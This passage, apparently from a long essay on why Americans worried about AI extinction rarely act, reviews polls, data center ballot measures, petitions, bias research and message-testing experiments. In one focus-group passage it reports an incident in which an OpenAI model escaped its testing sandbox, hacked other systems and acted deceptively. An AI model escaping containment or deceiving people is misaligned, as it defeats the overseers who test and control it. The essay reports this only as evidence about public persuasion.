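The reasons people give are mostly local as well. In TrueDot.ai's poll, 23% named higher electricity bills as their concern about data centers, 15% named harms from AI, another 15% strain on the grid, and 13% water use. OpenAI's funding is a reason for some caution, since the company would presumably prefer complaints about bills to complaints about AI. But other polls also point to local effects. In a University of Houston poll that Lundry cites, 76% of Texas voters thought a nearby data center would raise their electricity costs. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) found that most Americans expected data centers to harm the environment and local resources, though few claimed to know a lot about them.

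Pollsters disagree about which local effect matters most. Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) uses spring polling to argue that many people care more about what a data center would do to life in their community than about the power bill. The votes in Wilmington, Ohio, fit that view. The city council had rezoned about 546 acres of rural land for data centers, and the developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer. About 80% of voters still overturned the rezonings, even though no project was left that could raise their bills. They may have wanted to keep the land rural, or to rebuke the council. In TrueDot.ai's poll, 28% said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, while 23% cited the facilities themselves.

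Concern about AI still affects how people see data centers. In Buchanan's focus groups, people described data centers as "soulless" places where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether the buildings would expand surveillance. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor who spoke at the same webinar, thought that broader anxiety about AI influenced these views, and that executives' own warnings about job losses and other risks had reinforced that anxiety. He didn't estimate the size of the effect.

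Lundry found that the side favoring restrictions averaged 76% of the vote where the ballot used the words "data center" and 64% where it didn't. Hostility to the words could explain the gap, but five of the nine measures without them were procedural rules, such as requiring a citywide vote on big developments, and such rules may be less popular for reasons unrelated to AI.

The 15% who named AI harms are probably the best available estimate of how many people object to data centers mainly because of AI. That group includes people worried about jobs, privacy and deepfakes, which all concern the public more than extinction does. The share motivated mainly by extinction risk must be smaller, perhaps much smaller. The ballot measures are good evidence that Americans will act against the AI industry when it affects their town, but they do little to show that Americans fear extinction from AI.

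### Marches and signatures

Campaigns about the danger of AI itself have drawn far fewer people. On February 28, 2026, the groups PauseAI and Pull the Plug led a march through King's Cross, a London district where several AI companies have offices. A few hundred people came, making it among the largest protests against AI up to then, and their complaints ranged well beyond extinction. By comparison, as many as a million people gathered in New York in June 1982 to protest against nuclear weapons.

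Petitions have drawn more support, as expected, since signing one takes only a minute. More than 30,000 people signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), which introduces an interview with Nate Soares, describes all the signatories as experts, but the letter was open to the public.

The non-profit Future of Life Institute organized the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which goes further than a pause and calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. More than 100,000 people had signed the statement by the end of that year.

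That number is large for a petition on an abstract subject but tiny compared with the number of people who report concern in polls. YouGov found in spring 2026 that 45% of American adults, or about 120 million people, were concerned about AI ending the human race. Even if every early signatory had been American, there would have been roughly one signature for every thousand worried adults.

Signing takes almost no effort, so effort can't explain why the other 999 didn't sign. Most of them have probably never heard of the statement, and others may have thought a signature would achieve nothing. A petition's total therefore reflects the campaign's reach as much as the strength of public feeling. Turnout at a march is a better sign of strong feeling, because marching takes a day, but it also depends on organizers and publicity.

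The AI industry organized too, and with much more money. Leading the Future, a political network backed by Silicon Valley investors and the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, announced about $100 million when it launched in August 2025. Its affiliates supported candidates from both parties. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that groups like it struggled to turn their spending into victories. So the small scale of protest against extinction risk doesn't mean the public sided with the industry.

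### Worried people who use AI

By YouGov's measure, worry about extinction from AI was nearly as common in spring 2026 as in April 2023. The introduction to the Soares interview suggests that daily use displaced the fear. People started using AI for work, for school and to plan their children's birthday parties, and "collectively, we just stopped talking about the end of the world." People may have stopped talking about it by early 2026, but the YouGov results don't support the claim that they stopped worrying.

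AI users worried more than other people in YouGov's April 2023 poll, so frequent users were over a third more common among the worried than among the public as a whole. Many more people use AI now, so the ratio may have changed, but some people clearly both fear AI and use it often.

One could call it hypocrisy to worry about AI and still pay for it. Suppose that Joan pays $20 a month for a chatbot and asks it to check how two drugs interact. If she really thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone, why is she funding it?

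She fears a machine that doesn't exist yet. The chatbot on her phone isn't going to kill anyone, so she can use it and still want companies to stop well short of superintelligence. Some of the voters in Buchanan's focus groups reasoned this way about data centers. When he explained that data centers support GPS and Netflix, they answered that those services already worked fine and asked why anyone needed more.

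Her subscription does help to pay for the next model, so the objection has some force. But if the company has 50 million subscribers, her leaving would cut that income by one part in 50 million, and she would lose a tool she uses every day. In the earlier inequality, *r* is tiny and *c* is not, so she can keep the subscription without being apathetic. Many people have even less choice, because an employer or a school expects them to use AI. Using AI can also cause fear, since the heaviest users are well placed to notice how quickly it improves.

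People's use of AI shows that they get something out of it, as the trade-off thesis assumes. It is weaker evidence that they don't fear AI, because most adults also support limits that would affect them little. In the Quinnipiac poll of September 2026, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI even if those standards slowed development.

### Which parts of the response are weak

AI is a low priority for most voters. A large minority include it in a long list of important issues, but almost nobody puts it first. Extinction risk affects even fewer votes, almost none judging by the midterms, and protests about it are very small.

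There is considerable support for controlling AI. Besides the 86% in Quinnipiac's poll, voters surveyed by Cygnal hardly mentioned AI as a reason for their vote, but placed AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies as industries for Democrats to crack down on. The ballot measures are stronger evidence than poll answers, because most had legal force and they could leave a town with fewer jobs and less tax revenue. People seem quite willing to restrain the AI industry when someone else raises the issue, but much less willing to raise it themselves.

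Many people could fit this pattern without being apathetic. Someone who puts the risk at 5%, and would make extinction her top priority only at 30%, can vote on grocery prices and tell a pollster she wants safety standards without contradicting herself. The pattern is harder to explain for the 27% of registered voters who told The Argument that AI was likely to cause human extinction. If Cygnal's figure is even roughly right, nearly all of them voted mainly on other issues.

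## Why extinction is hard to think about

Nearly all the voters who think AI will probably cause human extinction seem to vote mainly on something else. One explanation is that people are bad at thinking about dangers this large. Psychologists have mostly studied the relevant habits of thought in settings such as famine and genocide, where they try to explain why people care so little. But many people say they are worried about AI, so a bias that only lowers worry can't explain why they do so little about it.

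### Large numbers and weak feelings

Scope insensitivity is the neglect of how many lives are at stake. In the best-known experiment on it, Desvousges and colleagues (1993) asked three groups how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The groups offered $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000, so a hundredfold increase in birds raised the offer by a tenth.

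Many other surveys have found that people do offer to pay more for a larger benefit. *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, a reply to critics who thought the evidence was thin, counts more than 30 tests that asked separate groups about different amounts of a benefit. It seems safest to conclude that people take the size of a benefit into account but don't value it in proportion to its size.

Scope insensitivity might explain why people say extinction would have to be so likely (a 30% chance, for the median American) before preventing it became society's highest priority. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this insensitivity in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, the published version of the five studies behind that figure. They asked 1,000 Americans for their threshold, but first had some of them give one for the death of everyone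 in a city of one million.

Thinking about the city first lowered the median bar for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but it made no significant difference when people weighed extinction prevention against health care, education and three other issues. If people had ranked extinction low because they failed to grasp its scale, a reminder of the scale should have raised its ranking. In another of the studies, 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying probabilities by stakes didn't raise its ranking either.

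Psychic numbing is a fading of concern as the number of victims grows. Slovic (2007), in *If I look at the mass I will never act*, an essay on why people ignore genocide, compares the feeling that deaths arouse to the perceived brightness of a light, which grows more slowly than the light itself:

*F* = *N*ᵝ

Here *F* is the strength of feeling, *N* is the number of lives at stake, and *β* is an exponent below 1. If *β* is 0.5, as in some studies of brightness, eight billion deaths would feel only about 89,000 times as bad as one, and the death of 80% of humanity would feel 89% as bad as the death of everyone.

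Slovic's evidence includes an experiment reported in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1997). Respondents decided how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when 15,000 people were at risk and 100,000 when 290,000 were. Slovic infers that respondents valued saving 9,000 people in the smaller group more than saving ten times as many in the larger one. They may also have treated the share of lives saved as a sign of the institute's quality.

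Two other studies in the 1997 paper found that people judged saving a fixed number of lives more beneficial when fewer lives were at risk overall. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization*, repeated both studies with a total of 4,799 participants. They reproduced one result twice. In three attempts to reproduce the other, people instead preferred to save the same number of lives out of a larger group. They did not retest the grant experiment.

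Slovic also makes a stronger claim, that compassion can collapse, so that people give less to many victims than to one. In an experiment he ran with Small and Loewenstein, people could give up to $5 of their earnings to the charity Save the Children. They gave far more after reading about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old in Mali, than after reading statistics about millions of hungry people. In *Compassion Fade* (2014), Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues found a small drop even with two children. Swedish students gave an average of 24.5 crowns to one child and 21.5 crowns to a pair.

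This stronger claim has not held up well. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications, records that Maier and colleagues repeated the Rokia study in 2024 and found no effect. *The elusive power of the individual victim* reports no difference between charity appeals about one victim and those about many. *Compassion for all* (Meier, 2023) reports that real online donations contradict the pattern.

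Numbing also does not easily explain why people say they are worried but don't act, since people who feel little should report little concern. A defender of the numbing explanation could answer that people who tick "somewhat concerned" are expressing a judgment, not a feeling. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, far fewer people were very concerned about extinction than about deepfakes. That result is consistent with the defender's answer, but it is equally consistent with people thinking that deepfakes are far more likely.

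### Growth, memory and death

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate anything that grows by a constant percentage. In 1975, Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to continue a series growing this way by intuition, and often two-thirds of them gave answers below a tenth of the correct one. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) applies the bias to AI and notes that it affects even highly educated people who know about it.

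Suppose that AI can do tasks that take a person one hour, and that the length of task it can do doubles every six months. After a year it can do four-hour tasks. Someone who extends that gain in a straight line expects 16-hour tasks after five years, or two days' work. The correct answer is 1,024 hours, or about half a working year.

A person with exponential growth bias would expect the danger later than it will come, without necessarily thinking it smaller. She could worry about AI and still see no hurry, so the bias could explain part of the gap. But Trippenbach and colleagues infer its role from general psychology, not from a test of how people forecast AI. Also, someone who expects progress to slow may not be making an arithmetical mistake.

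People also judge how common something is by how easily they can remember examples, a shortcut that psychologists call the availability heuristic. Tversky and Kahneman, who described it in 1973, found that most people thought K was more common as the first letter of an English word than as the third. The reverse is true, but words that begin with K are easier to recall.

Trippenbach and colleagues' best evidence on AI comes from web searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the 2023 statement and other prominent warnings. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to AI, so deaths that have already happened evidently get more attention than the possibility of extinction.

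Memory might also explain why YouGov's respondents chose nuclear war far more often than AI as a likely cause of extinction. Nuclear war has never come close to killing everyone, but people have seen pictures of Hiroshima. Memory doesn't easily explain why more people chose an asteroid than AI, though, since nobody alive remembers an asteroid destroying a city. Films could have made asteroids easier to imagine, but *The Terminator* should then have done the same for AI.

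The campaign group PauseAI says in *The difficult psychology of existential risk* that people have heard many predictions of the end of the world, all of them wrong so far. Those failures are a fair reason to be suspicious of people who make such predictions. They are weaker evidence about the danger itself, because anyone alive to check the record will find that humanity has survived, however lucky it has been.

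Judging risks from memory would mainly make people think extinction is less likely, or rank it below other problems. It can't explain why people who already think AI is likely to cause human extinction don't act.

Avoiding thoughts of death could, in principle, make extinction hard to think about, because a frightened person may stop reading about what frightens her. Trippenbach and colleagues base their case on terror management theory, which holds that people reminded of death defend their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. In a 1989 experiment, Rosenblatt and colleagues had 22 municipal judges set bail for a woman accused of prostitution in an invented case. Judges who had first written about their own death set bail at $455 on average, and the others set it at $50.

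Such effects have proved hard to reproduce. In 2019, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and colleagues ran a preregistered replication of another much-cited experiment from this literature and found no effect. They also argued that the published results don't look like a complete record of a real effect. Even if the judges' result is sound, it shows people punishing an offender more harshly, which is very different from ignoring a threat to their lives.

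### Parfit's comparison

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to think that the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the opposite, because humanity could recover from the first war but would lose its whole future in the second.

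A little arithmetic shows what divides the two views. Let *N* be the number of people alive and *L* the number who would live later if humanity survived. A catastrophe that kills 80% costs 0.8*N* lives. Killing the other 20% as well costs a further 0.2*N* and also *L*. If every life counts equally and the survivors recover fully, the last step is the worse one whenever

0.2*N* + *L* > 0.8*N*, or *L* > 0.6*N*

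With eight billion people alive, the deaths of the last 20% are a greater loss than the deaths of the first 80% if they also prevent more than 4.8 billion future people from being born, counting each person equally. That is fewer than 40 years of births at today's rate. Someone who gives future people no weight will always find the deaths of the first 80% worse.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put this comparison to the public in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They replaced the war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered Parfit's 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes, and those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and 100% dying. The researchers counted those who chose the second as finding extinction "uniquely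 bad".

Only 23% of the British participants did so. The researchers gave other randomly chosen groups altered versions of the question. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. In a third, the researchers asked participants to consider the long-term consequences and told them that humanity could recover from a partial catastrophe and have a long future. In a fourth, they told participants that survivors would have a very long future without war, crime or sadness.

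| Version of the question | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and neglect the long-term consequences. The zebra and sterility versions support the point about victims, since both arouse less horror at immediate deaths, although the effect of sterility narrowly missed statistical significance in the American sample. In both countries, a reminder of the long-term consequences roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

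Besides directing attention, however, the reminder added the information that the survivors could recover, which was not in the basic version. Without it, some people may have assumed that if 80% of the population died, the resulting collapse would kill the rest. They would then see little difference between 80% and 100% dying, however much they valued the future.

The overall pattern appears solid, because the researchers replicated it themselves in American and Oxford samples. Coleman and colleagues later confirmed a simpler finding from the same paper, that most people consider extinction bad, but did not repeat Parfit's comparison. In the 2019 study, 78% of Americans said extinction would be bad, compared with 66% to 70% in the later American and Chinese samples.

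Americans gave reducing extinction risk a higher priority when asked about it alone than when asked to rank it against other issues. In one sample, 63% agreed that it should be society's very highest priority. Another sample ranked eight issues, and extinction came sixth on average, behind law and order and ahead of transportation.

### Bias or values

Calling these answers biased assumes that people ought to give future generations a lot of weight. Respondents may have thought about it and care more about people who already exist. On some ethical theories, extinction is bad only because of the suffering it causes, and nobody is wronged by never being born. Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024) note that people tend to have less moral regard for people in the future, which isn't necessarily a mistake. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) suggest that favoring near-term problems may be partly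 a rational preference for more certain outcomes, since it is hard to know what will help people centuries from now.

Schubert and colleagues reply that people's answers to the basic question may not be their considered views. A short reminder changed many of those answers. Participants who did better on a test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. People also seem to put some value on lives that haven't begun. Caviola and colleagues found in 2022 that people think adding a happy person to the world is good. Stijn Bruers, an evaluator quoted in *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, had only weak confidence in that result, because the answer may depend on which possible populations people are comparing.

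The reply applies to some people but not most. After the reminder, half of the British participants and 61% of the Americans still did not find extinction uniquely bad. The reminder was also one-sided, because it mentioned future generations but not the grief of the survivors. The shift was much larger when participants were told the future would be wonderful, but that isn't evidence of an earlier mistake either. Those participants had new facts, and it is reasonable to think losing a paradise is worse than losing an ordinary future.

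"Bias" is a fairer word when people contradict themselves or miscalculate. Slovic describes a study in which Kogut and Ritov asked for donations to treat either one sick child or a group of eight, and the single child received more. When people had to choose between helping one of the children and helping the other seven, 69% chose the seven. By their own standards, many people had been giving too little to the group. People who underestimate exponential growth are also making a mistake, whatever their values.

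The dispute about future generations matters less for AI than it may appear, because extinction would kill all eight billion people alive today. Even someone who doesn't care about future generations has a strong reason to prevent that. Parfit's comparison can help explain why people treat extinction like other enormous catastrophes, but not why they would do so little about either.

### Worry without a way to help

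A sense of powerlessness fits the gap between worry and action better than any bias that dulls worry, because a person can be very frightened and see nothing useful to do. Coleman and colleagues found that 92% of the Americans they surveyed thought humanity could at least slightly reduce the risk of extinction. But when another sample rated who could meaningfully reduce it, on a scale from 1 to 7, typical citizens averaged 3.0, the lowest of six groups, compared with 5.8 for governments and 4.9 for companies.

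Some of this is probably accurate, since one citizen can't do much. But people can also undervalue a contribution because it is a tiny share of the problem. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* calls this a "drop-in-the-bucket" effect. Joan's letter to Congress looks tiny compared with the whole problem, but under the numbers assumed earlier, it would save 0.4 of a life on average, which most people would consider worth an hour and a stamp.

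According to the same article, Cameron and Payne (2011) proposed that when people expect to be asked to help many victims, they turn down their feelings in advance to avoid being overwhelmed. This could also produce worry without action. People can tell a pollster they are concerned without having to do anything more, but they have a reason to suppress that concern when they expect a campaigner to ask for their Saturday.

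Convincing people that they can help may keep their compassion from fading as the number of victims grows. John Templeton Foundation's *The paradox of our collapsing compassion* describes experiments by Lim and DeSteno in which it no longer faded once participants believed their actions would make a tangible difference. One of their examples was giving to victims of the civil war in Darfur, where a donor can picture what the money buys. The effect of a letter about superintelligence is much harder to picture, and a comparable test for AI would have to count the letters people send rather than measure their feelings.

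## How the message and the messenger change people's response

People might do more about extinction risk if the message or the messenger were different. Framing experiments can test both ideas. Researchers randomly assign people to see different messages, or no message, and then ask every group the same questions. Random assignment should make the groups otherwise alike, so a clear difference in their answers probably comes from the messages.

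Worry, policy support and action can change independently, so an experiment on worry is poor evidence about policy support, and both are poor evidence about action. Research on AI messages has mostly measured worry and policy support, which take no effort to report, although the puzzle is why people don't act.

### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

After the 2023 statement, critics argued that talk of extinction drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Nature* made this argument in an editorial, and *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to it, quotes its complaint that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The complaint is based on the idea that people have a limited supply of worry. If so, people preoccupied with deepfakes and jobs could also have little worry left for extinction.

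Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the critics' claim in three experiments with 10,800 people. They registered their hypotheses in advance. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. All came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

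One group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as an existential threat. Another read about present harms and a third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the three sets would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

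| Effect of reading the existential-threat headlines | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18* | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the effects with an asterisk stayed significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing 69 hypotheses. An effect of 0.25 is equivalent to a quarter of readers moving up one step on the five-point scale while the rest stayed put. That is a modest change, but it came from only five headlines. The only sign of distraction is the −0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment.

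This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people dismiss present harms. It is weaker evidence against what many of the critics feared, because they were largely worried about newspapers, legislators and funders, who have limited space, time and money. Participants rated each harm on its own scale, so they never had to choose between harms. Governments' actions after the 2023 statement are also inconclusive. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud and privacy as well as catastrophic risks, but the British government's AI summit a few days later concentrated on extreme dangers.

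Hoes and Gilardi's results also don't show whether the headlines led people to act. The headlines changed what people thought AI could do, which isn't the same as making them worry about it. The earlier experiments included questions about signing a petition and supporting AI regulation, but in the article's main text Hoes and Gilardi report results only for capability, likelihood and impact.

### Jobs and children against extinction

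Trippenbach and colleagues argue that extinction warnings have failed to mobilize the public, and that campaigners should talk about jobs, children and relationships instead. They work in advocacy, at the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so any bias they have is probably toward finding a message that works rather than playing down extinction risk.

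A message test with 1,063 Americans in October 2025 compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent saw four randomly chosen messages, picked the most and least compelling as a reason to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative, and repeated this 15 times. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. It did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth.

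Random selection makes the comparison between the 18 messages fair. But the test had no control group that saw no message, and nobody had a petition to sign, so we can't tell from the result whether any of the messages would lead to action. The scores are also relative. A message's score rises when people pick it as the most compelling and falls when they pick it as the least, so one theme has to finish last even if all 18 messages would have led people to protest.

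Three messages per theme is also a small sample. The mental health theme did badly largely because of one message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was zero, meaning that people picked the other two as most compelling about as often as they picked them as least compelling. Different extinction messages might also have done better, though probably not as well as the jobs theme.

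The rest of the argument is not based on experiments. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland). It found that 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs, but respondents ranked AI itself below problems such as war and unemployment. A survey like this can show which worries are common, but not which would lead people to attend a meeting. The claim that people shut out reminders of death is an inference from general psychology, as the paper acknowledges.

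Trippenbach and colleagues also hope that anger about everyday harms will produce rules that guard against catastrophe, such as safety testing before a company releases a model. They base this hope on an analogy with environmental policy, where separate worries about air, wildlife and energy merged into one agenda. They concede that a campaign could get no further than something like age limits for chatbots.

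The November 2026 ballot measures support the first half of this argument. Higher bills and lost farmland got people in many towns to vote against the AI industry. The measures give less support to the second half, because a ban on data centers in one county doesn't stop a company from training the same model in another, and few of the campaigns seem to have asked for anything that would.

### An audience that already agrees

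A headline takes seconds to read, so a full argument may have a larger effect. In March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on the case for extinction risk. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience also asked questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after.

Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, agreement with the 2023 statement rose from 93% to 96%, a net gain of about two people. Only about six had not agreed at the start, so even a talk that persuaded everyone would have raised agreement by only seven points. Strong agreement had more room to grow, and it rose from 73% to 85%, a net gain of about 11 people.

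The 20-point jump in the median risk estimate also makes the change in people's estimates look larger than it was. People answered by choosing a range, and 61% chose the same range both times. The mean rose by only about six points.

We can't infer much about the general public from these results. The audience was self-selected, and only one of the 89 had never heard the argument before. By comparison, 70% of American voters agreed with the 2023 statement in a July 2023 poll, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. There was no control group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even when they answer anonymously. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left because they were unconvinced.

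The 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject are probably the most like the general public. Of these, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, for an average gain of 12 points. Among the ten self-described experts, nobody raised their estimate and two lowered it. Newcomers, who make up most of the public, may therefore be easier to persuade, but 15 volunteers are too few to be confident.

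A pilot study by Wilson fits the same pattern. After reading a three-minute article on superintelligence, 52% of participants became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56% became more supportive of federal regulation. These figures are shares of the people who read the article, not differences from a group that read something else.

### Who gives the warning

Most Americans don't trust the leaders of AI companies, who are the best-known people warning about extinction. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning of extinction can also advertise how powerful the technology is. If listeners suspect this, the same warning should persuade them more when it comes from an independent scientist.

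An experiment could easily test whether the messenger matters by showing everyone the same warning and randomly varying the name attached to it. No published experiment appears to have done this for extinction risk from AI. The closest evidence from 2026 is Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), which describes focus groups that a message-testing firm held in July and August. In a dial test, participants record their reactions from moment to moment by turning a dial as they listen.

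In the first round, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of a recent incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped from its "sandbox", a closed testing environment, then hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had never heard of this, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, dangers that had seemed speculative in July now seemed real.

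This suggests that a concrete event persuades people better than an executive's word. But Engagious didn't randomly assign people to the two scripts, and it made other changes between the rounds that could have helped. For instance, the second script admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it called AI dehumanizing instead of saying that it makes people dumber. Because the incident introduced both new evidence and a new source, its success doesn't show how people would have responded to the same evidence from Altman.

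One randomized study casts some doubt on how much the source matters. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans messages about public policies and varied whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the author. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, reports that the messages moved people's views by almost 10 points and that the label made no significant difference, even though most participants believed the label.

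Applying this to extinction would be risky. Readers can judge for themselves an argument about letting colleges pay student athletes, which was one of the policies, but they can't check a forecast that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, so they have to rely much more on whoever is making it.

Campaigners are already recruiting new messengers without waiting for better evidence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a gathering in Berkeley, California, where people who usually make videos about romance novels, climate change or tech tips got advice on how to warn their followers about rogue AI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues for recruiting more ordinary people. It describes a March protest outside Anthropic's office that drew at most a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white, with signs such as "May your GPUs chip and shatter". It is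 plausible that people listen more readily to someone like themselves, but this too needs to be tested in an experiment.

### Fear with and without a remedy

Two days after Coxon's resignation, Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon had not told people what they should do about the threat. If feeling powerless keeps worried people from acting, this is a serious omission. Researchers could test this by giving all participants the same warning, giving half of them a specific remedy as well, and counting how many in each half write to Congress. As with messengers, nobody seems to have published such an experiment on AI extinction.

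The focus groups offer a partial substitute. Participants supported six specific policies, including government tests of AI systems and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. Conservatives were more receptive to these policies than to "more regulation" in general. Participants responded badly to optimism about AI itself because they didn't believe many of the promised miracles in health, food and the economy. But such optimism differs from hope that a disaster can be avoided, and Engagious didn't compare warnings with and without that hope.

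National polls also suggest that people don't need to be frightened before they support AI safety measures. According to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems in June, three months before Coxon resigned. In late September, a Quinnipiac University poll found that the same share favored independent safety standards. The questions differ, but support in both polls was already so high that a scarier message could add little. If fear makes a difference, it is more likely to affect how high people rank the issue and whether they act on it.

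Some of the better evidence on action comes from politicians. Alfour (2026) reports in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* that the campaign group ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers on extinction risk in little more than a year. Of these, 112 backed its campaign, which names extinction and superintelligence and calls for binding regulation. Some people had advised the group to focus on current issues instead, and Alfour concludes that they were wrong.

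A politician who publicly endorses a campaign about human extinction risks some ridicule, so an endorsement is stronger evidence than a poll answer. ControlAI also had a specific request ready, and Coxon did not. But the account comes from inside the campaign, and lawmakers who accept such a briefing are probably more open to its message than those who don't. No comparison group of lawmakers heard only about jobs and deepfakes, so we can't tell whether the advice was wrong.

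### What a weaker message says about caring

Tests like Trippenbach and colleagues' don't establish that people are indifferent to extinction. If teenagers responded more to an anti-smoking poster about bad breath than to one about lung cancer, it wouldn't mean that they would rather have cancer than bad breath. They might already know about cancer, or expect to quit long before they get it.

In terms of the inequality *p* × *r* × *V* > *c*, a message about extinction can fail because people think extinction is unlikely (a low *p*), see no way to prevent it (a low *r*), or don't much mind it (a low *V*). Only the last would be indifference. The message test can't separate the three reasons because it measures their combined effect.

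In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, participants cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. So there is a gap between worry and action even on jobs, the most effective theme, and few would take it as proof that people don't care about their livelihoods.

Hoes and Gilardi also found a result that is harder to explain away. Participants rated the impact of existential outcomes about the same as that of present harms or AI's benefits. Anyone who really thinks the end of humanity would matter no more than a wave of misinformation has strange values, or at least a very low *V*. But the ten-point scale could partly explain the result, because a participant who gives misinformation an 8 can rate human extinction only two points higher.

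A better test would vary only the harm being prevented. Researchers could tell one group that a donation would reduce the chance of mass unemployment by one in a million, tell another that it would reduce the chance of extinction by the same amount, and compare what people gave. If the second group gave no more, that would be evidence of indifference or scope insensitivity.

### The warnings of September 2026

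Soares takes the opposite view from Trippenbach and colleagues. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he argues that people are ready to hear about the danger if campaigners speak bluntly, and that many in the AI safety community have been too timid. He had advised the drafters of SB 1047 to be much more explicit about extinction. That failed California bill would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. His evidence is mainly the reception of his book. This evidence has the same weakness as the Harvard survey, because people who respond well to a book have usually chosen to read it.

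Coxon's warning in September 2026 tested bluntness on a much larger scale. It spread around the world, and Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton was among those who backed it. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and be made safe, also backed it and now said that "most people could die". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why this warning had spread when so many others had not. It may have spread partly because Coxon had given up his job, which made the warning hard to dismiss as a sales pitch.

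The American polls of September 2026 gave higher totals than the one from October 2025, but their questions differed too much for the results to show how far opinion had changed. In Britain, concern was already high before the warnings. In an earlier December poll, YouGov found that 75% of Britons were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity.

The most useful comparison is YouGov's, which found that concern had risen sharply among liberals since 2023 but barely changed among conservatives. Some of that rise may have come before Coxon resigned, but the pattern matches what Engagious heard in July, when warnings from company leaders persuaded liberals and not conservatives. If the September warnings changed minds, they probably changed mostly liberals' minds.

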